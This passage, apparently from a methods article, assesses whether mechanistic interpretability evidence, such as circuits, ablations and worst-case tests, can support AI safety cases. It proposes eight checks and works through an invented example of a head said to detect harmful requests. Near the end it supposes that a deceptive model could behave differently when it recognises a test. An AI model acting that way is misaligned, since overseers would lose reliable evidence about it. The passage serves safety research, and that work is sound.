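|---|---|
| All analyses | 73% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement about layers only | 38% |

Real circuits agree more often than random ones, so they contain some information, but a 27% disagreement rate is high for evidence an auditor would have to rely on. Holding the sample of prompts fixed lowered the overall rate by only 0.1 points, so for a statement this coarse, the analyst's methods mattered far more than which prompts were sampled.

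The headline figure probably overstates the problem for a careful analyst, who wouldn't base a safety argument on a circuit that can't do the task. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and small circuits were right close to 50% of the time, about the same as guessing between two names. But restricting the comparison to large circuits isn't an adequate check, because circuits with 5,000 or more connections include nearly every component and so always agreed, even when they were chosen at random.

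The different circuits might still be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words. Mahale checked which prompts each circuit got right and found that agreement between circuits was barely above what their accuracies alone would produce. This counts against full interchangeability, though the largest circuits were about 95% accurate and so agreed on most prompts. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned repeat on Pythia-160M.

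### Testing circuits on their worst inputs

Average faithfulness can also hide the prompts on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts in three published circuits. These were the indirect object circuit, a circuit for giving a later year, and one for completing a Python function's description by naming its next parameter. For each task, they ran the circuit on 1,000 prompts, replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from each of 1,000 other prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

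| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The indirect object circuit did worst on prompts in which someone gives a "kiss" or a "necklace". One suggested explanation is that parts of the model outside the circuit may be idle in most contexts and become active in romantic ones. The data included only eight possible objects, so others could be worse. For the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt, which led the circuit to predict a parameter called "file" that wasn't in the original prompt. The later-year circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

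This test was harsher than the original ones because the replacement prompts could differ in place and object as well as names. That probably accounts for some of the high mean divergence. Still, the failures occurred on ordinary sentences that nobody had designed to cause failures.

The researchers also calculated how many samples such a test needs. With 59 independent samples, the largest observed divergence is an upper limit on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Their more precise version needs 31,236 samples to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. Both limits apply only to prompts drawn the same way as the samples, and an attacker would choose prompts differently.

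More recent work replaces sampling with proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits whose output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's for every point in a region around chosen inputs:

$$\lVert f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{model}}(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \text{ in the region}$$

This is a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only regions of small numerical changes to an input. A reworded prompt would usually lie far outside them.

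An explanation can also understate or overstate how well a model does on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets and then reduced the vectors that controlled an attention head to four dimensions. The simplified version gave almost the same answers as the model on familiar bracket patterns but often differed from it on unfamiliar ones, where the model still did well. A second simplification, which replaced the head's attention with all-or-nothing attention, did slightly better than the model on deeply nested brackets, so a safety argument based on it would have been too optimistic.

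### Eight checks

Some of the following checks come from published work. Those marked as inferences follow from the experiments on averaging and are suggestions, not established standards for safety arguments.

| Check | Failure it catches | Status | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the distribution and signs of per-input scores beside the mean | Dilution and cancellation | Inference | About 40 megabytes for 1,024 heads and 10,000 prompts |
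| Report results by prompt type, including combinations of types | An effect that is absent or reversed in a minority | Inference | Labels, and more prompts of rare types |
| Resample the prompts at least 100 times and compare the circuits | A circuit that depends on the sample | Published | Small if per-input scores are available |
| Repeat the analysis with other defensible methods | A claim that depends on the analyst | Published | Many more searches (1,320 in Mahale's study) |
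| Run the method on a randomised network | A finding that the method would produce anyway | Published | As few as 20 randomised runs |
| Test circuits on each other's prompt types, in both directions | Prompt types that need different circuits | Published test, inferred use | 56 tests for eight types |
| Search for the worst inputs | Rare failures | Published | From 59 prompts to tens of thousands |
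| Match the wording of the claim to the evidence | A conclusion that goes too far | Published | None |

The resampling check comes from Méloux and colleagues, who tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They think researchers should report when their circuits fall short. The threshold is demanding, since circuits in their own resampling experiments averaged 0.56. Passing it doesn't rule out the possibility that the model uses several mechanisms.

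Mahale proposes that analysts list every method they could defend and report the share that leads to the same statement. In that study, 41% of the methods led to the most common statement, which is below even the most lenient threshold of 80%.

The test on a randomised network comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the problem in a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, uncorrected tests linked the model's activations to whether a review was positive. With 20 randomised networks for comparison, the smallest possible p-value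 is 1/21, just under 5%.

Rai and colleagues used the two-way transfer test to study circuits, but requiring it in a safety argument is an inference from their results. The search for worst inputs follows uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to say what kind of claim they are making and which alternatives remain open. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence that AI governance needs, similarly recommends that policymakers narrow the claims they ask developers to support if mechanistic evidence can't be made reproducible enough.

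### A hypothetical claim about head H

Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that "head H detects harmful requests" and supports the claim with an ablation experiment. Removing H lowers the probability of refusal by an average of 0.12 over 2,000 harmful prompts and has no effect on 2,000 everyday questions (all numbers are invented).

| Type of harmful request | Prompts | Average effect of H on the probability of refusal |
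|---|---|---|
| Direct, in English | 1,400 | +0.16 |
| Presented as fiction, in English | 400 | +0.05 |
| Direct, in other languages | 200 | −0.02 |
| All | 2,000 | +0.12 |

The breakdown by type already limits the claim, since there is no sign that H helps in other languages. H also adds 0.8 on only 280 of the direct English requests and nothing on the other 1,120, which limits the claim further. The model may not use H on those 1,120, or backup heads may compensate when H is removed. The developer could check for compensation by holding later heads fixed.

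A claim that a head "detects" something needs separate evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In one of its examples, suddenly silencing a brain region involved in zebra finch song disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing disrupts singing by disturbing other regions that the song does depend on. The paper recommends stating the operation a component is said to perform and testing predictions that follow from it.

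H may respond to alarming words rather than harmful intentions. If it detects harm, it should respond less to a question about keeping a dog away from rat poison than to a request for help with poisoning someone. The everyday questions in the developer's experiment can't test this, because few of them would mention poison.

Suppose the developer adds 1,000 harmless prompts with alarming words and compares H's activity on them with its activity on 1,000 harmful prompts. H averages 0.4 on the harmless prompts and 0.6 on the harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The difference is about 22 standard errors, so it is certainly real, but H is still a poor detector for any single request. If the scores follow bell curves, a cutoff at 0.5 would miss 31% of the harmful requests and flag 31% of the harmless ones.

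A transfer test could show whether H's output carries a general signal of harm. The developer would move that output from a harmful request in English to a matched harmless one in French, and check whether the model became more likely to refuse. The developer should also run the test from French to English. As a control, the developer would move H's output between two harmless requests, since Quirke's experiments showed that such controls can have effects just as large.

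The developer should also read the harmful requests on which H was least active and, separately, those the model complied with. If H was inactive on the requests the model complied with, it failed on the cases that matter most to the safety case. If H was active on them, as some heads in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* were, it may be detecting harm without causing a refusal.

The developer could use the evidence in the table to defend this version of the claim: "Removing head H sharply lowers the probability of refusal on about one in five direct harmful requests in English like the 1,400 we tested." This is still useful, but it gives little reason to expect the model to refuse the next request.

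### Cost, false alarms and the case for behavioural tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that resampling can reuse saved activations and that many comparisons with randomised networks need no retraining. The transfer tests, the repeated analyses and the search for bad inputs need more resources, so developers could reasonably reserve them for claims that the safety case depends on.

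A harder problem is the number of possible prompt types. Five languages, four styles and ten topics make 200 combinations, so 2,000 prompts would give only ten per combination. If the model fails on none of those ten, the upper limit on its failure rate for that combination is still 26%. Statistical models can also use data from similar combinations, but this pulls unusual results towards the average and could hide the type that fails. It is probably better to choose a few types in advance, based on where a failure would do the most harm, and test each one heavily.

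Testing many heads and prompt types also produces false alarms. With 1,024 heads and ten prompt types there are 10,240 tests, and about 512 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an effect would have to be about 4.6 standard errors from zero. For one head named in advance, with ten types, 2.8 standard errors would be enough. A strict threshold makes real failures easier to miss, and in safety work a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. A developer could use a loose threshold to find suspicious cases and then test only those on new prompts.

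Perhaps the best objection is that behavioural tests make head statistics unnecessary. The simplest way to learn how often a model refuses harmful requests in French is to send it many such requests and count the refusals. The count includes the effects of every head, so nobody has to work out what any head does. The objection seems right for ordinary claims about failure rates.

Behavioural tests are weaker evidence if the model may act differently when it recognises a test. Barez and colleagues consider them unreliable against deceptive models, and Anthropic similarly argues for examining a model's internals because a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions. *Position* also considers the alternative of limiting what a model can do, whatever its intentions. Such limits bound the risk only while they hold, whereas mechanistic evidence concerns a property of the model itself.

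But *Position* also acknowledges the worry that mechanistic evidence could be just as fragile and merely look more scientific. To find out whether head H adds anything, the developer could use its activity to predict which of a new set of harmful requests the model will fail to refuse, before testing the model's behaviour on them. If those predictions are no better than predictions from the wording of the requests alone, the safety case doesn't need head H.
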